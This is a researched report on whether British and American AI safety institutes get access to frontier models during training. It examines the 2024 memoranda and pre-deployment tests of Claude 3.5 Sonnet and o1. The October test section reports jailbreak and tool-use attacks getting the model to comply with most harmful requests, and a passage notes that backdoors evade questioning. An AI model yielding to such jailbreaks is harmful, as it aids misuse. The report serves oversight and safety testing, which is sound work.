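# Do government safety institutes' testing agreements reach AI models before training ends?

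## What are the institutes, and when does training end?

The British and American governments each run an institute that tests frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical weapon. To test a model before release, an institute needs the cooperation of the developer, the company that trains it. Since 2023 developers have cooperated under voluntary arrangements, which officials usually describe as testing before release. But a developer may train a model for months before releasing it, and testers who get access only in the last week see a nearly finished model. Whether testing happens during training depends partly on what the institutes can ask for and partly on what counts as training.

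### The two institutes

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023 to give governments an empirical picture of how safe the most advanced AI systems are. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* explained the new name by saying that the institute would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle added that the institute's work would not change. Its website describes it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a government ministry. That description may be out of date, because the Cabinet Office published *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) jointly with the institute and a differently named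 ministry, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport.

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) after the president's 2023 executive order on AI. It placed the institute in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency for measurement science and technical standards. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", but according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would stay inside NIST, make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of their models.

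The testing body's third name came from an order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 and the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order told all departments and agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" or "SI". By mid-October, news agencies were calling the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists nearly the same duties as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

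It is less clear who directs the American institute, CAISSI, than where it sits on the organisation chart. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) says the news site The Information learned in October of a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. The Associated Press story in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) says the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices.

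Neither institute can grant or refuse permission to train or release a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that UK AISI has no legal power even to make companies share their models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, describes the institute as "not a regulator" and counts the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in British law and policy. CAISSI's published duties include no power of approval either. In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary framework for early access. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), rules out its use as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

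The tests do not certify that a system is safe. The AI Security Institute's account of its first year, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, says the science is too new for anyone to do so.

### How a developer makes a frontier model

A model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the developer starts with random weights and a huge collection of text, code and other data. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Thousands of chips repeat this for weeks or months. The resulting model holds a great deal of information and can continue almost any text, but it follows instructions unreliably.

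During a training run, the software saves the model's weights at intervals. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint, or in some sources a snapshot. Developers use checkpoints to resume a crashed run from the last save and to find out when something went wrong. A checkpoint is also a working model, so an outside tester can put questions to it while the developer continues training.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into something people can use. The developer typically trains it on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring system rates the attempts, and training makes the approaches that scored well more likely. The scores may come from human preferences, another model, or an automatic check such as running a program's tests. This stage can make the model much more capable, especially at long coding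 and reasoning tasks, so a measurement at the end of pretraining cannot establish what the finished model will be able to do.

Safeguards, the measures meant to stop harmful use, come in two kinds. Refusal training is part of post-training and changes the model's weights. Filters and monitors screen the model's inputs and outputs without changing its weights. Developers can build and adjust filters and monitors very late, so the model may be complete before the product is.

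The developer then picks a release candidate, often from several post-trained versions, and tests it. Employees may already be using the model for their own work, including writing code. This internal use can begin well before release, and the House of Commons committee treats it as a separate gap, alongside training and containment. The developer continues to update the model after release. UK AISI's account of its first year mentions web search and other new tools, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of material) for particular fields, and longer context windows, which let the model take in more text at once.

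### Four stages at which a tester might arrive

For the purpose of asking when a government tester gets access, this sequence reduces to four stages.

| Stage | What the developer is doing | What a tester could receive |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pretraining under way | Running the main prediction training | A checkpoint with broad knowledge that follows instructions unreliably |
| 2. Post-training under way | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | A checkpoint whose skills and conduct are still shifting |
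| 3. Near-final model before release | Making last adjustments, finishing safeguards, choosing a candidate | A version close to the one the public will get |
| 4. After release | Selling and updating the product | The public product, or a special version of it |

"Pre-deployment access" means access before public release, so the phrase literally covers the first three stages. The institutes' own descriptions use release as the dividing line. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memoranda in August 2024 for access "prior to and following" public release, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes UK AISI testing systems before and after deployment. Neither wording excludes or guarantees access to a model in mid-training.

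In practice the phrase often means the third stage. In its account of its first year, UK AISI wrote that it now did pre-deployment testing, then described a "more sophisticated" approach of testing at intervals across a model's whole life, including when a model overtakes the previous best during training. Its presentation of this as a further step suggests that its pre-deployment work did not routinely include training runs during the period it was describing.

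The length of the usual testing window also suggests that most testing happens in stage 3. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators tend to get days rather than weeks. They compare this with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. A window of a few days that closes at release will nearly always fall in stage 3. A window of 20 business days could reach back into stage 2. Charnock and colleagues consider this a drawback, because the model may change so much in those weeks that the evaluators test something too different from what the developer releases.

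Thorough testing takes time, however. UK AISI planned its tests in tiers. The lightest tier consists of automated tests and takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. The deepest adds expert attacks on the model and sometimes studies of how much it helps human users, and can take several weeks. An institute that wants to finish the deepest tier by release day has to start on an earlier version of the model, so some results may not apply to the released one.

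### Access during training and access to old checkpoints

Because developers save checkpoints, a tester can examine a partly trained model long after training has finished. Suppose a developer pretrains a model from January to April and saves a checkpoint in February. A tester who gets that checkpoint in February has access during training, while one who gets it in June has later access to a saved checkpoint. Both could run the same tests and get the same results, but only in February could the developer respond by altering the rest of the run, tightening security around it or stopping it. By June, the results would be useful only for research into how an ability developed, which may well help with the next model.

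The word "checkpoint" is therefore weak evidence by itself that an evaluator gets access during training. Charnock and colleagues list checkpoints as a kind of access an evaluator might have, and define them as versions "from various points during training". Under that definition, a developer could save a checkpoint during training and share it only after training ends. A promise of checkpoints is a promise of access during training only if it gives a date for that access, or at least states that training will still be running.

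### What a tester may be able to see

The depth of testers' access is separate from its timing. The shallowest form is an interface through which testers send queries and read the answers, much as a customer would. Developers can also switch off the outer filters. They can show the model's visible reasoning, the working that many models write out before they answer, which helps testers tell a real limit of ability from a refusal or a poor effort. They can also supply a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer any request, so that refusals don't stop testers from measuring what the model knows. A developer can make a helpful-only model alongside the finished product, so a tester who has one may still have arrived no sooner than stage 3.

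Charnock and colleagues class all of this as black-box access, because the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. In their scheme, grey-box access adds a partial view of the inside, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, and lets testers fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access lets testers see all of the model's internal computations and change them. Deeper access can reveal dangerous abilities that testers would miss by only questioning the model, but it is riskier for the developer. Word probabilities alone can reveal details of a model's size and design, and someone with white-box access might reconstruct some of the weights. Developers can reduce that risk by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting testers work through a controlled interface, or by having the testers come to them.

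A developer can also share documents about what went into the training data, how its safeguards work, and what its own tests found. These range from a bare assurance to full internal reports with transcripts. METR, an independent evaluator, once received a statement from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. According to Charnock and colleagues, documents and access to the model do not substitute for each other. For example, a backdoor, meaning a behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off, is very hard to find by questioning the model, even for a tester who has read everything about the training data.

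An institute's depth of access to a model is independent of when it gets that access. It might have full white-box access to a finished model, or only be able to query a checkpoint taken during pretraining. Staff on site could be watching a training run in progress or reading files about one that has already ended. So a report of "deep" or "unprecedented" access doesn't show at what stage the institute got it.

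### Why training has no clean end

Pretraining usually has a clear end date, but training as a whole often doesn't, because a developer can continue post-training a model after release and ship the result as an update. The public then has one version while the next is at stage 2. The stages therefore apply to each version of a model separately. An institute that tests the released version is at stage 4 for that version, but may not have reached any stage for its successor.

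One pretrained model can also yield several products. A developer might turn the same pretrained weights into a fast, cheap assistant in March and a slower model for difficult coding work in July. A tester who studies the July model in May does so after pretraining but during post-training, when the March assistant has already been on sale for two months. Even before pretraining ends, developers can try out post-training on a checkpoint from the main run.

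A workable rule is that training for a given release ends when the developer fixes the weights it will ship. The boundary with stage 3 is still imprecise, because a near-final model may have a little post-training left. A tester who receives such a model five days before the developer fixes the weights has technically had access before training ended. That access is much less significant than access halfway through pretraining, or at the start of a long stretch of reinforcement learning, when most of the training that will shape the model's conduct is still to come.

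## What did the 2024 agreements promise?

### The testing statement at Bletchley Park

The 2024 agreements grew out of a statement that governments and companies made on 2 November 2023, the last day of the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. Ten countries and the European Union took part. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names the companies as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China had joined the summit's general declaration on AI risks a day earlier but is not among the participants in the testing statement.

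The participants agreed that new models need rigorous assessment "before and after they are deployed", and that outside evaluations should happen at both points. Deployment is the only marker of time in the document. The word "training" does not appear, and "life cycle" appears once, in a passage on how developers and deployers share responsibility for safety.

The statement also contains no promise by any company to hand over a model. The participants "recognised the importance" of working together on tests and expressed a "shared ambition" to put the session's outcomes into practice. The closest thing to a deadline applied to UK AISI, which was to have its evaluation process ready for the models due in 2024. Most of the companies on the list are American, but the statement gave Britain no clear claim to test American models. The governments described their role as ensuring that outside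 evaluations took place for models "developed within their countries", while keeping their freedom to protect their citizens from models deployed there.

Britain's then prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a "landmark agreement" to test new models before release and welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen Britain's existing "privileged access" (*Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Bracknell News reported that the deal was voluntary, and that Sunak expected binding requirements to become necessary but wanted to move quickly without laws for now. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, warned at the summit that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability" (UK government, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, 2023).

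The published statement does not record any firmer promises the companies may have made in private, so when journalists and MPs later asked whether developers had broken their promises, it was hard to establish what those promises were.

### Did UK AISI get the models?

By February 2024 the companies were pressing UK AISI to work faster. According to Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests*, they wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found flaws. A testing contract would normally settle both points, but three months after the summit the two sides apparently had settled neither. China Daily, relaying a Financial Times report, said people close to the companies saw no legal duty to change or delay a product because of the tests.

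In April, Greg Clark, then chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan whether UK AISI had seen the models that developers were about to release, and whether developers had made the changes it requested. Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024) records her reply that the institute was testing models before and after deployment, in line with the Bletchley agreement. She would not name the models, saying that information was highly commercially sensitive. She answered the question about changes only by saying that the government expected "relevant action" where the institute found risks.

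That spring Politico reported that UK AISI had been unable to test some developers' unreleased models. In May, Clark's committee said it was "concerned", though it cautioned that the reports might not be true. According to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*, the committee wanted ministers to disclose which models the institute had tested before deployment, whether any developer had declined to make changes, and which developers, if any, had refused access. The MPs wrote that a refusal would contravene the "reported agreement" at Bletchley. The word "reported" suggests that they had not seen a text containing such a promise either.

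UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published the same month, was more positive. In it, the institute's chair wrote that the institute had tested a frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement from the leading companies". The two accounts are compatible, because some developers may have cooperated while others held back. By November, officials said the institute had tested 16 models in its first year, according to Hersey's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (2024). That total presumably includes models that were already public, since the institute had run a large exercise on public models in April.

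The argument was about whether UK AISI would see some models before release at all, which is a much weaker requirement than access during training.

### The partnership between the two institutes

On 1 April 2024 Donelan and her American counterpart, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding between their governments. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), an official summary rather than the full text, says the institutes "intend" to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, collaborate on research, share information, explore staff exchanges and carry out at least one joint test on a "publicly accessible model". Such a model has already reached the fourth stage, after release. The partnership took effect immediately, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*.

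No developer was a party to this memorandum, so it could not require one to give either institute access to a training run or even a finished model. It could only help each institute learn from the other. The two sides would share information only as far as national laws and contracts allowed, so a developer's confidentiality terms with one institute could keep results from the other. The arrangement worked at least once in 2024. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June and passed the results to the American institute.

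The public accounts of the memorandum differ on model access. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, a one-sentence notice, includes an agreement to "share model access". That would be a substantial term, since a developer that opened a model to one institute might then have to accept testers from both. Yet it appears neither in the official summary nor in Donelan's written statement to MPs, UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), which lists the same activities as the summary. Either the notice is loosely worded, or the summary leaves out something the governments agreed. The possible omission is a reason for caution about the American memoranda with developers, which the public also knows only from an official summary.

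### The August 2024 memoranda, phrase by phrase

On 29 August 2024, US AISI announced that it had signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. In the announcement's one sentence on access, NIST wrote that each memorandum "establishes the framework" for the institute to receive access to "major new models" from the company "prior to and following their public release". NIST updated the web page in February 2025, but the bulletin it sent out on the day of the announcement has the same sentence, so the wording is original.

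A framework for receiving access is weaker than a duty to give it. The sentence could equally describe a memorandum that obliges the company to supply every qualifying model or one that sets out confidentiality rules and points of contact, then leaves the two sides to agree on each test as it comes up.

The announcement does not define "major new". A definition could use the computing power spent on training, scores in tests of ability, or the company's own version numbers. UK AISI had a working rule for its own choices, which in its first year was to concentrate on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing models in general ability. It mentions training compute as one rough way to identify them. Without such a rule, it is unclear whether the term covers a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model, a large update to one already on sale, or a new product post-trained from old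 pretrained weights. A model that a company builds only for its own staff is harder still to classify, because there is no public release date for access to precede. It is also unclear whether a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining counts as a major new model or as an unfinished part of one.

"Prior to" sets a deadline for access but no start date. Suppose a developer begins pretraining in January, fixes the final weights on 20 August and releases the model on 1 September. An institute would have access prior to public release whether it received a checkpoint in February or the finished model on 31 August, eleven days after training ended. "Following" sets no end date, so it could cover a week of testing after release or several years.

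Even the deadline is a little vague, since developers often release a model to selected customers first. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in Axios' *AI giants pledge to share new models with feds* that the institute would test models "before widespread deployment", which could mean after some customers already had them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the arrangement "pre-release testing of our future models", according to SC Magazine. One-line comments to the press are weak evidence of what a contract contains, but both men described when testing would happen relative to release, as NIST had.

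The American announcement also gives no details about what "access" includes. By then, UK AISI had worked out what it needed for a good evaluation: a helpful-only version of the model alongside the public one, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, a way to fine-tune the model, and regular technical discussions with the developer's staff, who would also share their internal test results. It also wanted guarantees that developers would not log its tests. The American announcement does not mention any of these, or checkpoints.

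The announcement omits three other details that affect timing. The first is when a company must tell the institute that a new model is coming. An institute can't request a checkpoint from a training run it doesn't know about. President Biden's 2023 executive order created a separate duty to report large training runs, but the announcement does not connect the memoranda to it. The second is how long each test would last, which matters because early access would be of little use for most purposes if testers had only two days. The third is how long the memoranda themselves remain in effect.

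Finally, the announcement does not cover what happens if a company supplies a model late or not at all, or if testers find a serious danger a week before launch. US AISI planned to work closely with UK AISI and give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, but this plan did not require the companies to wait for the feedback or act on it.

### Legal status and the missing texts

Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes the memoranda as "non-legally binding agreements". This is probably right, since memoranda of understanding are usually non-binding. NIST used the words "agreements" and "Memorandum of Understanding" and did not comment on whether a court could enforce them. The title doesn't settle the question, because a memorandum can combine non-binding statements of intent with binding clauses on matters such as confidentiality.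 FedScoop noted that the memoranda went further than the voluntary safety commitments 16 companies had made to the Biden administration, because they provided for the government to examine models. However, they may well have given the government no means of insisting on that examination.

The full texts would resolve much of this, but neither NIST nor the companies appear to have published them. There is also no known release of them under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law on public access to government records.

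Recent requests under that law have sought other records. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) sought the text, participants and legal basis of the framework for reviewing models that the Trump administration drew up in 2026. When the agencies did not produce the records, the group sued. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) names two White House offices, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau as defendants, but not NIST, which would hold the 2024 memoranda. Even a complete win might therefore not get the memoranda released, and a win looks distant. The administration later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement it had reached with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

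One set of military contracts with the same companies has become public, and readers could easily confuse it with the testing memoranda. The Intercept (2026) obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, about deals the Department of Defense signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Under those contracts, each worth up to $200 million, the companies agreed to build prototype AI tools for the military. They are not agreements to let an institute test models.

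The announcement therefore can't settle whether the 2024 memoranda, since renegotiated, included a clause on access during training. The lack of any mention is slight evidence against one, because such access would have been a notable achievement for a new institute and NIST had every reason to publicise it. But developers guard their training schedules closely and might have agreed to such a clause only if it stayed unannounced. Elizabeth Kelly, US AISI's director, also said that day that the institute looked forward to "beginning" its technical work with the companies, so NIST was describing a plan, and the details may have come later.

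### UK AISI's "more sophisticated approach"

UK AISI's account of its first year is better evidence of practice in 2024. In it, UK AISI proposed testing models throughout their life, including when one overtakes the previous best during training. It wrote that a "more sophisticated approach would test" in this way, which suggests that it did not yet do so routinely.

The proposal also depends on arrangements that no public agreement of the time contains. UK AISI suggested using benchmarks of general ability to detect when a model had passed the previous best. Somebody has to run those benchmarks on successive checkpoints during training. The institute needs standing access to the run if it does this itself; otherwise, the developer has to tell it promptly when a checkpoint beats the previous best score. Either way, the two sides must agree in advance which benchmarks count and how quickly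 testers can start, because the developer continues to train the model while they talk.

Other passages in the same account show that the institute was far from this. It called doing rigorous work to "tight timelines, particularly pre-deployment" a key challenge, and it designed its experiments and drafted parts of its reports in advance so that it could start testing as soon as a model arrived. As one remedy, it was considering doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, earlier versions similar enough to the final one for the results to carry over. A proxy might come from late post-training, which would count as access before training ended. But UK AISI wanted proxies to stand in for the release version and so gain time, and a checkpoint from early pretraining would not serve that purpose. It had not yet worked out how similar a proxy would have to be.

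Sixteen AI companies had already signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Computer Weekly reported that these voluntary measures included assessing risks at every stage of a model's life cycle. Those stages include training, but the commitments covered what the companies would assess and gave neither institute a right to examine a model during training.

In 2024, an institute could still have occasionally seen a model before its training ended. UK AISI was describing its general approach, and a developer could have shared a mid-training checkpoint for one exercise without either side mentioning it. UK AISI's account is also weaker evidence about US AISI, which had its own memoranda and may have negotiated different terms. But US AISI signed with the two companies only in August 2024 and planned to work closely with UK AISI on feedback, so it is unlikely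 to have had access to models much earlier in their development than UK AISI did.

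## Which versions of the models were tested in 2024?

Three tests from 2024 are the best public evidence of when access began in practice. UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 20 June, two months before US AISI signed its own memoranda with developers. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. All three models are now old. Epoch AI's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024)* ranks the upgraded Sonnet third of 80 models at its release but 157th of 248 in a later count. The institutes' test scores are therefore useful mainly for what they show about the versions the testers received.

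The developers and the institutes have published these basic facts about the tests:

| Model | Version tested | Period of access | Domains | When the developer saw the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | "Near-final model" | No dates given | Not given | Not given |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | "Pre-deployment version" | "Limited period" before release, no dates given | Biology, hacking, software and AI development, safeguards | Before release |
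| o1 (December) | "Early version" without all its safeguards | "Limited period" before release, no dates given | Biology, hacking, software and AI development | Before release |

### June: a near-final Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, the safety document for the June model, says that UK AISI tested a "near-final model". It does not explain how that version differed from the released one, when UK AISI received it, what the institute tested or what the institute found. Anthropic very likely heard the findings before launch, but the document doesn't confirm this.

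The model's knowledge cutoff, the date of its most recent training data, narrows the timing a little. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, which covers the October models, gives the June model's cutoff as April 2024. If the near-final version had the same cutoff, it could not have existed before April, so UK AISI had it for about eleven weeks at most. It probably had much less time, because Anthropic first had to train on that data and then do most of the post-training.

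UK AISI's access may also have been limited. Anthropic wrote that its own staff used "internal research techniques" to get answers the model would otherwise have refused. A forum post about the release, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, argues that UK AISI probably had no such help, since Anthropic would have mentioned it. The post contrasts this with Google DeepMind, which had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. Anthropic may have left the detail out, however. If the post is right, late access made the problem worse, because a near-final model has already had most of its refusal training.

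This test fairly clearly belongs in stage 3, the near-final model before release. But that placement relies on the developer's description of the model as "near-final", and some post-training may still have remained.

### October: the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Much more is public about the October test. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) notes that this was the first time the two institutes had shared results from parallel testing of an unreleased model. The institutes published the results on 19 November, four weeks after the model's release. In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) wrote that each ran its own tests and that they gave Anthropic their initial findings before launch.

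US AISI tested hacking ability with Cybench, a public set of 40 puzzles from professional competitions. In each puzzle, the model has to find a hidden string of text in a simulated computer system, usually by exploiting a security flaw or breaking a code. US AISI gave every model ten attempts at each puzzle and counted the puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded. The upgraded Sonnet solved 13 puzzles (32.5%) and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%), a difference well within the measurement error.

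UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, which experts had graded by the skill they demand. At the "apprentice" level, meant to match someone with one to three years of professional experience, the upgraded Sonnet solved five of 14 challenges (36%) and the best comparison model solved four (29%), so this difference is also a single challenge. On the easier "technical non-expert" challenges, the upgraded Sonnet solved 90% and the best comparison model 82%. Every model failed the three hardest challenges.

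UK AISI's staff also helped the model with some challenges it had failed, to see how much help it needed. In one challenge with three security flaws, the model consistently found two but showed no sign of being able to exploit the third, even with hints. Testing this way gives a better idea than a pass rate of what a skilled attacker could do with the model, but it takes staff time during a short testing period.

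The clearest findings concerned safeguards. Both institutes tried jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. US AISI found that versions of publicly known jailbreaks got the model to comply with most harmful requests in every category it tested. UK AISI reused unchanged an attack it had tuned on the June model. On one public set of harmful questions, the upgraded Sonnet complied 77.8% of the time on a single attempt, and with 97.8% of the questions at least once in five attempts. A second attack, aimed at the model while it used software tools, raised its compliance with harmful tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%. But the success rate of one old attack, over twenty attempts, fell from 53% on the June model to 19% on the upgraded one.

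UK AISI concluded that these safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. Both institutes added that other developers' models had similar weaknesses. The shorter *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, by US AISI and UK AISI, specifies that they tested a particular version of the safeguards and that a developer has other ways to prevent misuse. Neither document records whether Anthropic changed anything in response.

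This test also belongs in stage 3, with more confidence than the June one. The institutes called the model by its commercial name, reported no faults in its tool use, and could test its refusals in detail. Pretraining was almost certainly long over. The upgraded Sonnet has the same April 2024 knowledge cutoff as the June model, so Anthropic probably made it by giving the same pretrained model more post-training. Still, the institutes warned that an updated version might produce different results, so they did not treat the tested and released versions as strictly identical.

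### December: an early version of o1

OpenAI trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that they tested an "early version" of o1, which had faults in tool calling and output formatting and lacked the full set of safeguards planned for the public release.

Those faults matter in this kind of test because the institutes ran the model as an agent. Their software sent the model a task and a list of tools, the model replied with a command, the software ran it and sent back the result, and the cycle repeated. If the model wrote a command in the wrong format, the software couldn't run it, and the attempt could fail even though the model had worked out what to do.

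The institutes dealt with this in five steps:

1. Staff ran preliminary versions of the tests on practice tasks and read through the results, looking for problems that might be holding the model back.
2. They adjusted the prompts and the simulated environments to fix the problems they had found.
3. They ran the full set of tests.
4. Some problems remained, so they went back to the practice tasks and worked on making the errors less frequent.
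5. They ran the full set again, reviewed the results and wrote their report.

The institutes' fixes for o1 included simple mechanisms to help the model recover from an error. The second run of o1 used up part of the "limited period" of access. The institutes had needed only one full run for the upgraded Sonnet, apart from correcting a few bugs.

On Cybench, o1 solved 18 of the 40 puzzles (45%) within ten attempts, while the best comparison models solved 14 (35%). The standard error, a measure of how much a score might shift with a different sample of puzzles, was about 8 percentage points for each model, so the 10-point gap could be due to the choice of puzzles. But o1 solved every puzzle that any comparison model solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them did. It solved one of those three in all ten attempts, another in three and the last in one. The improvement was therefore probably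 real on these puzzles, though it was concentrated in cryptography. No model solved any puzzle that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

UK AISI's hacking results were less favourable to o1. It solved 79% of the non-expert challenges, against 90% for the upgraded Sonnet. The technical report gives inconsistent figures for the apprentice level. Its summary of findings gives both models 46%, while the detailed results give o1 36% and the upgraded Sonnet 46%. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the shorter account published on 18 December, also gives 36% and 46%, so those figures are probably correct.

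In the other domains, o1 mostly matched or trailed existing models. It averaged 48% on US AISI's machine-learning tasks, where 100% means matching the best human solution, compared with 49% for the best comparison model. It completed 50% of UK AISI's software engineering tasks, compared with 67% for the upgraded Sonnet. In biology, US AISI found it weaker than human experts on most sets of questions, though access to software tools helped it considerably with DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI kept its biology results private, as it had in October.

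The institutes cautioned that a version "better optimized for tool use might exhibit better performance on many evaluations", and made no claims about any other version of o1. They did not test safeguards this time and gave no reason, but jailbreaking a model that lacked some of its safeguards would have revealed little about the public product.

### Was o1 still in training?

The phrase "early version" shows that OpenAI later changed the product, but it doesn't prove that the institutes had access during training, because the later changes may not have involved the model's weights.

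The missing safeguards could have been filters and monitors rather than refusal training. In its safety document for o1, OpenAI (2024) listed both kinds among its mitigations. It also described "pre-mitigation" models, research versions that go through different post-training and skip the extra safety training. If the institutes received one of these, OpenAI had left out the safeguards deliberately. The formatting faults are better evidence of unfinished training, since a developer would normally fix them with more post-training. But OpenAI might also have fixed them by changing the software around the model or explaining the expected format more clearly.

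OpenAI was probably still training o1 that autumn. It wrote that its red teamers, outside experts who look for dangerous or unwanted behaviour, had snapshots "at different stages of training" from October to early December. METR had "an earlier checkpoint". Some outsiders may therefore have had access at stage 2, during post-training. But OpenAI mentioned the two institutes separately and wrote only that they had tested "a version of the o1 model".

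Even OpenAI's own tests show how loosely people use these labels. OpenAI described the model in its main risk tests as "near-final". In December 2024, thezvi's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* quoted an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon, saying that the company had run those tests on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions. Apparently a "near-final" version can also be an "earlier" one, which makes the word "near-final" in Anthropic's June document slightly less reassuring. Thezvi hoped that the institutes, at least, had tested the released o1, but their report later showed that they had not.

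The test of o1 therefore falls somewhere between late stage 2 and stage 3. It cannot have been in stage 1, because the tested version could already reason through long tasks, which OpenAI taught the model to do after pretraining. The faults and the word "early" make stage 2 slightly more likely, but this evidence is too weak to count o1 as a documented case of access during training.

### How timing affected the results

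A short testing period tends to understate what a model can do. Users have months to find better prompts and tools, while the institutes had limited time and mostly used one basic agent design. The institutes expected users of both the upgraded Sonnet and o1 to discover techniques they had missed. UK AISI wrote that it could not estimate the upper limit of o1's abilities in the time it had.

Short tests also leave little opportunity to check how stable a score is. In the o1 report, the institutes used the upgraded Sonnet as a comparison model, and its scores had changed since the October test, from 32.5% to 35% on Cybench and from 36% to 46% on apprentice-level challenges. Each change amounts to about one challenge. The changes could have come from chance, from changes to the tests (UK AISI counted 13 apprentice challenges instead of 14) or from differences between the pre-release and public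 versions. The published figures aren't enough to separate these causes. Small gaps between two models in a single round of testing are therefore weak evidence that either is more capable.

Failures in an unfinished model are also harder to interpret, because they may reflect faults that the developer is about to fix. One of UK AISI's tests gives the model tools that may be broken and checks whether it notices. The version of o1 that UK AISI tested succeeded in 24% of attempts, compared with 73% for o1-preview, the earlier model in the same series. o1 may have been worse at spotting broken tools, or its own trouble with calling tools may have lowered its score, but UK AISI did not say which. METR had a similar problem with its checkpoint. Even after adapting its software to the model, it judged that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, including cases where the model did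 not use the tools correctly. METR also lacked information about the format in which OpenAI had trained the model to call tools, and a page of technical documentation might have helped as much as several more days of access.

High scores on an unfinished model are easier to interpret than low ones. Solving 18 puzzles shows that the tested version could do at least that much, which a developer can take as an early warning. Failing the other 22 is poor evidence that the released model would fail them too. To rule out a dangerous ability, an institute would have to test the final version as well, or show that nothing important had changed since the version it tested. In the October report, the institutes planned longer tests after release, as far as their agreements allowed. Such tests can correct an underestimate, but only after the public has the model.

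## How far into development did access reach in 2025 and 2026?

In 2024 the institutes tested near-final models, though o1 was perhaps still in late post-training. In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both described working much more closely with the institutes. One phrase in Anthropic's account is the best public evidence that government testers had begun to see systems earlier in development.

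### Anthropic's "various stages of model development"

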